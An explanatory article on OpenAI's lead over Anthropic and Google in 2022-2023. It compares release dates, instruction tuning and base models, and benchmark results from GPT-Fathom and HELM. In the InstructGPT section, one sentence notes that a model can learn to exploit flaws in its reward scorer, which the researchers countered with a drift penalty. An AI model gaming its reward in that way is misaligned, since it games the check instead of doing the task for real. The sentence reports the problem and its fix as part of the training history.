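# How far ahead OpenAI's language models were of Anthropic's and Google's in 2022 and 2023

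## The models, their release dates and the claim that OpenAI was far ahead

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Seven former OpenAI employees helped found Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Google worked on language models in its own research division and at DeepMind, a London laboratory it had owned since 2014. It merged its main AI research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind in April 2023.

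By the usual account, OpenAI was far ahead of Anthropic and Google in 2022 and 2023. The most quoted version comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who said on an investors' podcast in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had had two years of runway, "pretty much uncontested". Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella claims OpenAI had two years of runway* also reports that he doubted anyone would get a two-year lead with such a model again. In late 2025 OODA Loop's *OpenAI's lead under pressure as rivals start to close the gap* described a "huge early lead" that Google and Anthropic were only then wearing down. It quoted Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that two years earlier OpenAI "was leading ahead of everyone else". The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) took the lead for granted and asked how OpenAI had fumbled it.

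Nadella is not a neutral source, because Microsoft has a large financial interest in OpenAI. It invested $1 billion in the company in 2019 and later at least another $10 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported. By October 2025 it held 27% of OpenAI, a stake that StationLM's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025) put at $130 billion. Much of the money also returns to Microsoft, because OpenAI pays to train and run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nadella's claim could still be true, and as Microsoft's chief executive he was better placed than most people to know what OpenAI had. But the benefits he went on to describe were commercial. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the "Google, Microsoft, or Meta"*, the alliance had helped Microsoft win Shopify, Stripe and Spotify as cloud customers from Amazon and Google. That is evidence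 of a lead in selling AI, which a company can have without a lead in the models themselves.

Press accounts of the time often do not separate OpenAI's lead from Microsoft's. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023) presented it as Google's answer to "Microsoft's early lead". A year later, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is facing the AI arms race with urgency* (Brady and Gordon, 2024) still credited Microsoft with "a clear lead in the AI era". Microsoft's lead consisted largely of OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's products. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made this point when he offered to compare Google's models with Microsoft's own side by side on any day, saying of Microsoft, "They're using someone else's models." The advantage did not last. Kahn (2026) found that Microsoft engineers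 were racing to build an AI personal assistant in January 2026 and were behind.

### How the models work and how researchers test them

A model that has only been trained to predict text is a *base model*. It continues whatever text someone gives it, which isn't the same as doing what they ask. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On a web page, a request like that could easily be part of a list of similar requests, so more topics are a sensible guess at what follows. The later model InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back.

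The difference between the two is *instruction tuning*, further training that makes a base model do what users ask. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the method. The first step was *supervised fine-tuning*, in which hired labelers wrote good answers to requests like those customers had sent, and the model learned to imitate them. Next came *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Labelers ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. OpenAI then trained the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

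Users can also get more out of a model without training it. In *few-shot prompting*, they put a few solved examples before the question, so that the most likely continuation is a solution to the new one; "5-shot" means five examples. Google's Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, credit GPT-3 with first showing that large language models could learn tasks this way. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after filling six trays with twelve rolls each and selling two thirds of them, a model that answers immediately must produce "24" in one step. A model that writes out its steps can first work out that there were 72 rolls, then that 48 were sold, and then subtract.

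That problem resembles the ones in *GSM8K*, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The other test that matters most for 2022 and 2023 is *MMLU*, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, and a score of 40% is only about 15 points above chance. Scores on both tests depend on the *test setup*: the prompts, the number of examples, the answer format and the scoring rule. If one lab reports a 5-shot score and another reports a score with chain-of-thought prompting, the difference between the scores reflects the prompts as well as the models.

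### What each lab released, and when

The table gives the date each model became public and who outside the lab could use it. An API is an interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers.

| Lab | Model | Public date | Who outside the lab could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | May 2020 (paper), June 2020 (API) | Approved developers; no waitlist from November 2021 |
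| OpenAI | text-davinci-001 (InstructGPT) | January 27, 2022, as the API's default | API customers; a beta had run for more than a year |
| OpenAI | code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 | March 15, 2022 | API customers |
| OpenAI | text-davinci-003 | November 28, 2022 | API customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | The public, free of charge |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; developers from a waitlist |
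| Anthropic | 52-billion-parameter research model | December 2021 (paper) | Nobody but hired crowdworkers |
| Anthropic | Claude | March 14, 2023 | Partner companies, and others on request |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 11, 2023 | Anyone in the US and UK; businesses through the API |
| Google | LaMDA | May 18, 2021 (demonstration) | Nobody until August 2022, then small groups in the US |
| DeepMind | Gopher | December 2021 (paper) | Nobody |
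| DeepMind | Chinchilla | March 2022 (paper) | Nobody |
| Google | PaLM | April 4, 2022 (paper) | Nobody in 2022 |
| Google | Flan-PaLM | October 2022 (paper) | Nobody |
| Google | Bard | March 21, 2023 | People in the US and UK who signed up |
| Google | PaLM 2 | May 10, 2023 | Bard users and developers |
| Google | Gemini | December 6, 2023 | Bard users got the mid-sized version; the largest came out in February 2024 |

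OpenAI's column of names has misled many people. In March 2022 (on March 15, according to Analytics India Magazine), OpenAI introduced text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 in a post about new features for editing and inserting text. It presented them as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its line of models for writing software. Developers could tell that something had changed. One remarked in the forum thread under OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* that the new model had information about events after the start of the Covid pandemic and the old one didn't, and a reply confirmed that its training data included text from as recently as June 2021. Developers learned only toward the end of 2022, from a list for researchers, that these models were not GPT-3 but a new family, GPT-3.5. The list, which is reproduced on scuttle.klotz.me, gives code-davinci-002 as the base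 model, text-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned model built on it, and text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002.

Customers had been paying for GPT-3.5 for eight months when ChatGPT launched. VentureBeat (2022) reported text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT in the same week, and OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT in its announcement as a refinement of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI's lead therefore began before ChatGPT's launch, which is when the public noticed it.

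Anthropic's column is shorter and starts earlier than most people would guess. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a series of models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers got that model to behave as a helpful assistant mostly by putting fourteen made-up conversations in front of each exchange. By April 2022 Anthropic had switched to RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose the better of two replies at each turn, and the researchers updated the model with the new choices about once a week.

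That was a working chat assistant, made with the technique behind ChatGPT more than seven months before ChatGPT came out. Bai and colleagues noted that InstructGPT and LaMDA both used somewhat larger language models than theirs. But their model of human preferences went up to 52 billion parameters, while OpenAI's InstructGPT work had stopped at 6 billion. Anthropic clearly had the method, but the public had no way to find out whether its assistant was as good as OpenAI's. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, lists the assistant with no link and no license. Claude came out on the same day as GPT-4, after what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) called a closed alpha with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. Everyone else had to request access. Some weeks later, tens of thousands of people were on the waitlist, and VentureBeat could not establish how many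 had got in. Ordinary users in the US and UK could count on access only from July 2023, when Anthropic opened a public website along with the model described in its *Claude 2* (2023).

Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. At Google's developer conference in May 2021, Pichai had LaMDA talk as if it were the planet Pluto, as The Next Web's *Google's new AI can have eerily human-like conversations* (2021) reported. In its own post, *LaMDA*, Google called minimizing the risks of such models its highest priority, and it gave the public no access to LaMDA for another fifteen months. It then began to admit small groups of Americans to a test app, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022). The app included LaMDA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests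 of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022).

When Google finally released Bard, it did not use its best model either. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, said that Bard ran on a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", and Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023) called it a smaller version. Google had announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, almost a year earlier. People who tried Bard and GPT-4 in the same week in March 2023 were therefore comparing OpenAI's strongest model with a reduced version of a model that Google had first shown in 2021. This was a fair comparison of the two products but very weak evidence of how the two labs compared.

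### Three separate claims

"OpenAI was far ahead" can therefore mean at least three things, and the same evidence does not settle all of them.

The claim can mean that OpenAI had *the best model anyone could use*. Among these three companies, that is close to true by default for most of 2022, because Anthropic and Google offered outsiders almost nothing to compare with text-davinci-002. Meta had released OPT, an open imitation of the original GPT-3, but Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), who tried that December to trace where ChatGPT's abilities came from, mention that many people who tested OPT found it "just bad" beside text-davinci-002. They also wrote that ChatGPT went well beyond what many researchers expected. Those expectations came from the original GPT-3, so the surprise shows how far OpenAI had moved in two years rather than how ChatGPT compared with PaLM, which hardly any of those researchers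 could have tried.

The claim can mean that OpenAI had *the best model that existed*, released or not. This is the meaning that matters for questions about technical ability, such as what each lab knew how to do and how long the others would have needed to copy it. It is also much harder to check. The evidence has to come from the rivals' papers, the few outside testers to whom the labs gave access, and records of when each lab finished training its models, since all three sometimes held finished models back for months. Google's papers are a reason not to assume that OpenAI had the best model. By April 2022, Narang and Chowdhery could list four models newer than GPT-3 that had achieved record few-shot results on many tasks, none of them from OpenAI.

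It can also mean that OpenAI had *the best product*. In Madrona's *IA Summit 2024*, Brad Gerstner, one of the two investors to whom Nadella made his remark, says that OpenAI reached more than $4 billion in revenue "not because they built a model" but because ChatGPT shocked people as a product. User numbers and revenue are good evidence for this claim but poor evidence for the other two, because ChatGPT was free and open to everyone from its first day, while Claude had a waitlist. That alone would have produced a huge difference in users between two equally good models.

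Almost no evidence on the two claims about models will emerge beyond what dates from the period. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024, so outsiders can no longer use better tests to compare them with Claude or PaLM.

How far one lab is ahead of another can be measured in two ways. A *capability gap* is the difference between two models' scores on the same measure at the same time. A *lead time* is the time between one lab reaching a level and another lab reaching it. Suppose one lab's best model scores 70% on MMLU and a rival's scores 60% in the same month. The capability gap is ten points, but the lead time could be four months or two years, depending on when the rival reaches 70%. Converting the gap into a lead time requires some knowledge of how fast the rival is improving.

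Release dates alone don't show how far ahead OpenAI was. Claude came out in March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. That gap would equal OpenAI's lead only if Claude had just become as good as ChatGPT was at launch. Claude could have reached that level well before March 2023, or it could still have been below it when it was released.

Nadella's two years have a similar problem. When he spoke, ChatGPT was almost exactly two years old. "Two years of runway" may mean that nobody overtook OpenAI during that time, while "a two-year lead" ought to mean that rivals in 2024 were only reaching what OpenAI had in 2022. The first could be true even if OpenAI was never more than a few months ahead.

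## Whether instruction tuning or a better base model produced OpenAI's jump

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and text-davinci-003 in late 2022, OpenAI began training its commercial models to follow instructions and also replaced their base model. How hard OpenAI was to catch depends on which change improved the models more. Instruction tuning is cheap, and Anthropic was already using RLHF by April 2022, but a better base model requires a new and enormously expensive training run.

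### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and what labelers preferred

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The supervised fine-tuning used example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which the labelers had written. The next stage used about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers. The labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, so a single ranking gave up to 36 pairwise preferences.

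The model trained to predict these rankings gave each answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean 50%, a one-point lead for A means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and an algorithm called PPO. A model can learn to exploit flaws in this kind of scorer, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model's answers drifted too far from those of the supervised version. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model got worse at several standard tests.

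Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. That is a wide margin, given that labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The main test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. But the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, or with labelers who had not produced training data.

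People much preferred the tuned model, but that doesn't show that it knew more or could reason better. In the paper's most famous result, labelers preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion because it did what they asked. The small model was much less able. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, it got 56% with few-shot prompting, while the large one got 79%. In translation from French to English, it scored 27.7 on the standard scale, against 39.9 for the large one.

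The same tests show the effect of tuning alone on the largest model, because the base model is GPT-3 both times. Apart from a large gain in truthfulness, the changes were mostly small, and some scores fell. With few-shot prompting, tuning raised the HellaSwag score from 79% to 82%, and the score on a test of whether one passage implies another from 61% to 77%. It lowered the score on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, from 35.3 to 33.3, and the translation score from 39.9 to 36.8. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 69%.

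OpenAI explained the effect in much the same way, saying that tuning unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It reasoned that tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data that went into the base model. Ouyang and colleagues' figures support the claim about computation. The full RLHF run took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations per second. A rival with a good base model therefore needed little additional computation for the tuning.

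In 2021 Google researchers published FLAN, a collection of existing language tests rewritten as instructions, and another group published a similar collection called T0. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-trained version 78% of the time and to the T0-trained version 79% of the time. All three models were versions of GPT-3, so the result compares training methods on one base model and cannot show whether OpenAI's models were better than Google's.

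Even as a comparison of training recipes, the test favored OpenAI because it used requests from OpenAI's own customers. About 57% of those requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification and question answering, which make up most of FLAN and T0. A model trained mostly to give short answers will naturally do worse at writing stories. The result does support the view that OpenAI had an advantage in data, since it could train on requests from paying customers and Google had no such customers for its large language models.

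### OpenAI's old models under one test setup

InstructGPT's before-and-after comparison covers only GPT-3. Measuring what the new base model contributed requires testing the later models too, under the same conditions. Researchers from ByteDance and the University of Illinois did this in *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), while the old models were still available. *GPT-Fathom* compares OpenAI's models from GPT-3 onward on more than 20 tests, with the same prompts and scoring rules for each model.

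The table gives scores on three of the tests, in percent. The MMLU scores are 5-shot, and the GSM8K scores use eight examples and chain-of-thought prompting. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python programs and a computer checks whether they work. The HumanEval column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

| Model | Base model | Tuning | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
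| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | None | 34.3 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Supervised | 39.9 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised | 46.7 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| code-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | None | 69.1 | 60.2 | 24.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised | 62.1 | 47.3 | 29.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised, then RLHF | 63.7 | 59.4 | 57.6 |

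The large gain on MMLU and GSM8K came between the base models. From GPT-3 to code-davinci-002, neither of which was instruction-tuned, scores rose 35 points on MMLU and 48 on GSM8K. The total gain from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 was smaller, because the tuned models built on code-davinci-002 scored lower than it did. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 7 points on MMLU and 13 on GSM8K. After RLHF, the GSM8K loss had almost disappeared, but the model was still no better than code-davinci-002 on these benchmarks.

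Tuning seems to have helped the old base model more, since text-davinci-001 scored 12 points above GPT-3 on MMLU. Some of that gap is probably an artifact of the scoring. Zheng and colleagues had every model write out its answer and then searched the text for the letter of an option. This method may mark a base model wrong for not writing its answer in the required form, even when it could have picked the right option. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that removing the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt led to far fewer usable answers from GPT-3 on most of the datasets where this was tried.

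GPT-3's score on HellaSwag depended heavily on how the test was run. Under Zheng and colleagues' rules it scored 22.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. OpenAI's researchers gave it no examples and counted the ending to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability as its answer, and it scored 78.1%.

The scoring rule puts base models at a disadvantage, and code-davinci-002 still beat its tuned successors on MMLU, so the finding that tuning didn't raise the MMLU score is fairly safe. The 35-point gap between the two base models is less safe, because the format may have lowered GPT-3's score more than code-davinci-002's. GSM8K is better evidence because the scorer took the last number in the text when a model didn't phrase its answer as expected, so formatting alone can hardly explain a rise from 12% to 60%.

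Small differences in the table are not reliable. In a second experiment with five examples, Zheng and colleagues got MMLU scores of 68.3% for code-davinci-002, 63.5% for text-davinci-002 and 65.4% for text-davinci-003, each within two points of the first set. Tuning therefore lowered text-davinci-003's score by roughly three to five points from that of the base model, code-davinci-002. With chain-of-thought prompting, the loss disappeared, and text-davinci-003 scored 64.2% to the base model's 62.8%.

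Tuning clearly improved programming. First-try success on HumanEval rose from 24.2% for code-davinci-002 to 57.6% for text-davinci-003, and nearly all of the increase came with RLHF. But when each model had a hundred attempts at each problem and needed only one to work, code-davinci-002 solved 91.5% of the problems and text-davinci-003 solved 89.6%. The base model could already write correct programs for most of the problems, and tuning made it much more likely to write one on the first try. That is a huge improvement for programmers, who would otherwise have to search through many failed programs for one that works.

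The size of the coding gain also depends heavily on the test setup. Zheng and colleagues sampled programs with high randomness, which hurts first attempts, especially those of base models. *CodeT* (2022) reports that code-davinci-002 reached 65.8% on HumanEval when tests written by the model were used to choose among its programs, a gain of 18.8 points. The model therefore scored 47% without this method, nearly twice what Zheng and colleagues measured. From that baseline, the improvement to text-davinci-003's 57.6% would be about 11 points instead of 33, although text-davinci-003 might well have done better under that setup too.

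Ye and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a similar conclusion from 21 other datasets, most of which test how well a model understands text. On most tasks, text-davinci-001 was the weakest model apart from GPT-3 itself. The supervised text-davinci-002 beat its base model, code-davinci-002, at two kinds of task and otherwise did about as well or worse. RLHF, used in text-davinci-003, added little. In judging the sentiment of laptop reviews, for example, code-davinci-002 got 97% right with three examples, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 got 85% and 86%. The researchers ran the base models on only 100 questions per dataset, so a score near 50% could be off by ten points in either direction, and the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single comparison.

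None of this is a controlled experiment. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available whenever it trained a model, so the data changed along with the method. For this reason Zheng and colleagues warned that their analysis "may not serve as a rigorous ablation study", meaning one that changes a single ingredient at a time. They suspected that training on computer code had made code-davinci-002 better at reasoning. That may be right, but the new base model also had newer text, and OpenAI did not publish what else distinguished it from GPT-3. Any of these changes, or several together, could explain the improvement.

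The chat model that OpenAI offered to developers in March 2023 doesn't fit this pattern well. It scored 78.2% on GSM8K, almost 19 points more than text-davinci-003, and Zheng and colleagues list it as a chat-optimized model built on text-davinci-003. If the two models differ only in later tuning, that tuning added a good deal of mathematical skill. For the 2022 models, though, most of the evidence suggests that the better base model produced the jump. The InstructGPT tests, which don't have the problem of changing data, support this, because tuning GPT-3 left most exam scores roughly unchanged.

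How much each change contributed to the models' appeal remains unmeasured. Ouyang and colleagues asked people which answers they preferred, but only for models built on GPT-3. Zheng and colleagues tested the new base model, as did Ye and colleagues, but both groups used questions with known answers. A customer who found text-davinci-002 far more useful than GPT-3 could have been responding to its stronger base model, its instruction tuning, or both.

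### The mistake about text-davinci-002

OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning of a base model other than GPT-3. In 2022 many people credited RLHF for OpenAI's jump because they believed the model was GPT-3 with RLHF.

When text-davinci-002 came out in March 2022, users took it for another RLHF model, which was an easy mistake to make. In announcing InstructGPT that January, OpenAI had described RLHF at length and said that the resulting models were now the default on its API. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had trained the versions available to customers with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe later. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed the footnote.

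Even people who studied text-davinci-002 closely believed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, examined the model's tendency to give almost the same answer every time to questions that allow many. The title originally ended with "due to RLHF", but the writer then heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the writer apologized for spreading the error and recalled discussing the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting.

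OpenAI later explained in its list for researchers that it had trained text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. When a commenter on the update asked which models had produced the top-rated answers, Jan Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, probably including very few base models. Some may have been RLHF models, in which case text-davinci-002 learned indirectly from RLHF. But it learned by imitating answers, without being rewarded for its own.

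OpenAI did use RLHF on text-davinci-003, which gave Conjecture's researchers a way to test the theory. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that the original post's results did not reproduce in that model. Mode collapse was more common in the supervised model than in the RLHF one, so the theory was wrong to attribute it to RLHF.

Most of the rise in scores from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 came with a new base model. A rival who wanted to match text-davinci-002 on exams needed a base model of that quality, and knowing about RLHF would not have been enough. Treating text-davinci-002 as GPT-3 plus RLHF therefore distorts the history of OpenAI's lead. If RLHF had lifted GPT-3 from 34% to 62% on MMLU and quadrupled its GSM8K score, any lab with RLHF and a base model as good as GPT-3 should have been able to match OpenAI. The base model's role is also a reason to be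 careful with the suggestion in HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers published in November 2022, that instruction tuning explained the ranking of the models.

### Which model was "early instruction-tuned GPT-3"?

Read literally, the phrase covers the tuned models that OpenAI built on GPT-3: the beta versions it had offered since January 2021, the InstructGPT models in the paper, and text-davinci-001. The best of these that customers could use was text-davinci-001. It followed instructions far better than GPT-3 did, but it got fewer than half of the MMLU questions right, solved about one in six grade-school mathematics problems and could barely program.

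OpenAI released text-davinci-002 47 days after text-davinci-001 became the default model. The newer model scored 15 points higher on MMLU and three times as high on GSM8K. OpenAI presented both as GPT-3 at first, so people who remember using "instruction-tuned GPT-3" in 2022 may well be remembering GPT-3.5, though the phrase can fairly mean text-davinci-001. The claim that OpenAI's models were far ahead of all others in 2022 is plausible only for text-davinci-002 and its successors, so those are the models to compare with what Anthropic and Google had that year.

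## Independent tests in 2022: OpenAI and Anthropic under the same conditions

In November 2022, researchers at Stanford University published a comparison of 30 language models from 12 organizations, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a research model from Anthropic that the public could not use. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2023) describes the tests, known as HELM. These tests are the best evidence from that year on how OpenAI's models compared with Anthropic's, because neither company chose the questions, wrote the prompts or scored the answers.

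Before HELM, each lab mostly picked its own tests. On average, a model's published results covered only 17.9% of HELM's core tests. The original papers for Anthropic's model and T5, an older Google model, had no test datasets in common. The Stanford researchers raised average coverage to 96%.

### How HELM ranked the models

The main ranking is based on 16 core tests, which Liang and colleagues call scenarios. Nine are question-answering sets, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The others involve ranking search results, summarizing news articles, judging film reviews, spotting toxic comments and sorting texts into categories. GSM8K is in a separate group of tests for particular skills.

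Every model got the same 5-shot prompts, which put the same five solved examples before every question in a test. The researchers ran each test three times, with different examples each time, on at most 1,000 questions. They kept the prompts simple and did not look for the wording that worked best for each model. Anthropic gave them access to its 52-billion-parameter model, Anthropic-LM v4-s3. Microsoft gave them access to TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model it had built with NVIDIA.

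The ranking uses a *head-to-head win rate*. On each test, the researchers compared a model's accuracy with that of every other model. The win rate is the share of all those comparisons that the model won:

win rate = comparisons won ÷ comparisons made

The main ranking has 28 models. It excludes OpenAI's two code models, which the researchers ran only on the tests of particular skills. With 27 other models and 16 tests, each model had up to 432 comparisons. Text-davinci-002 had the highest win rate, at more than 90%, followed by TNLG v2 and then Anthropic's model.

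A win rate above 90% doesn't show how large a model's lead was. A model that came second on every test would beat 26 of its 27 opponents each time and get a win rate of 96%, whether it trailed the winner by a tenth of a point or by thirty points. Many of the opponents were also tiny. The smallest had 350 million parameters, and beating it is no evidence of a lead over Anthropic. Measuring the size of OpenAI's lead requires the scores on individual tests.

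### Where OpenAI's lead was wide and where it was narrow

Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on all nine question-answering tests and on 12 of the 16 core tests. The table gives the three leading models' scores out of 100 on five core tests and three non-core tests (WikiFact, GSM8K and BBQ).

| Test | What the model has to do | text-davinci-002 | Anthropic's 52B model | TNLG v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
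| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a passage | 81.5 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | 66.8 | 61.0 | 60.1 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 57.0 | 49.8 | Below 49.8 |
| NaturalQuestions (closed-book) | Answer web users' factual questions from memory | 38.9 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| WikiFact | Complete a statement of fact | 38.5 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
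| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems | 35.0 | 16 or less | 16 or less |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 62.0 | 36.2 | Below 36.2 |
| BBQ | Answer questions about people without relying on stereotypes | 89.5 | 40 or less | 44.9 |

On HellaSwag the three models were effectively tied. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score near 80% by more than a point, so a lead of 1.1 points is weak evidence that one model is better. A model from the company Cohere, about the same size as Anthropic's, scored 81.1. Scores on the film reviews were also close. Text-davinci-002 and eight other models judged about 95% of the reviews correctly, and Anthropic's model judged 93.4% correctly. In ranking search results, text-davinci-002 scored 39.8 to TNLG v2's 39.7 on one set of queries and 65.3 to 64.7 on another.

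The MMLU gap is more substantial. Text-davinci-002 scored 32 points above chance and Anthropic's model about 25. A gap of about seven points is meaningful on an exam like this, but it doesn't show that only one of the models could do the work.

GSM8K comes closer to that. Text-davinci-002 solved 35.0% of the problems, and its base model, code-davinci-002, solved 52.1%. No other model in the study got above 16%. The same two models stood out on reasoning puzzles that needed hardly any knowledge. In one set, the model is given rules such as "If a cow is hot, then the cow is purple", is told that a certain cow is smart and hot, and has to work out what follows. Text-davinci-002 scored 65.1% on these puzzles. The next-best model not specialized in code, Meta's OPT, scored 29.4%.

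Other developers' models beat OpenAI's on some tests. On RAFT, the test of sorting texts into categories, Tsinghua University's GLM scored 85.8%, the original GPT-3 67.5%, text-davinci-002 66.7% and Anthropic's model 50.8%. Much of OpenAI's low score came from a single task, choosing studies for a systematic review, on which text-davinci-002 was right 40.8% of the time and several other models 97.5%. TNLG v2 had the best scores for summaries, although Liang and colleagues thought the automatic scoring mostly missed the differences in quality they could see. TNLG v2 was also much better at completing sequences of nested brackets, scoring 78.4% to text-davinci-002's 59.4%.

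Nearly all of these tests have short, fixed answers, but most customers wanted something else from a language model. In the study that included both companies, people judged longer writing only in the part on disinformation. Crowdworkers read headlines that six models had written to support a given belief, such as that COVID-19 was man-made, and rated how well each headline supported it. Text-davinci-002 averaged 4.22 out of 5 and Anthropic's model 3.98, a small but statistically significant difference. There was no clear difference in whether their text looked like a real headline. When the models wrote posts meant to sway or divide groups of voters, text-davinci-002 was better at supporting the intended goal, and Anthropic's model was better at being divisive. This was a small experiment on an odd task, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's model wrote far better than Anthropic's.

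### The Anthropic model was small and early

OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002, but the original GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Anthropic's model. TNLG v2 had ten times as many as Anthropic's model, but the two got similar scores on most tests. The clear exceptions were NaturalQuestions and WikiFact, which both require recalling facts. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models store more facts. If they are right, Anthropic could have closed part of its gap with OpenAI on factual questions just by training a bigger model.

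Size does not explain the gap in mathematics, since TNLG v2 was enormous and still solved no more than 16% of the GSM8K problems. OpenAI had evidently done something else to reach 35% with text-davinci-002 and 52% with its base model. Anthropic may have known how to do the same by the end of 2022, but the model it gave to Stanford provides no evidence of that.

Liang and colleagues date that model to December 2021, when Anthropic published its first paper on a model of this size. They also describe it as trained with RLHF, which Anthropic wrote about in April 2022, so the version they tested may be some months newer. It was a research model that Anthropic had never sold. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists a later model, the Claude of 2023, as Anthropic's first publicly released language model. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), published a year after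 the test by Liang and colleagues, compared text-davinci-002 with released versions of Claude.

HELM therefore sets a minimum for what Anthropic and OpenAI could do in November 2022. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 before the end of that month. Either company could also have had a much better model in-house, so the real gap between them may have been larger or smaller than the one Stanford measured.

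### Whether instruction tuning explains the ranking

Liang and colleagues noted that text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model were the only large models in the study that their makers had tuned with human feedback. Both finished in the top three, though Anthropic's was a tenth the size of TNLG v2. Liang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning "provides a broad set of advantages". Bommasani, Liang and Lee listed this finding first in *Language Models are Changing AI*, a summary for general readers. They called the practice "highly effective" but regretted that nobody outside the companies knew how it had been done.

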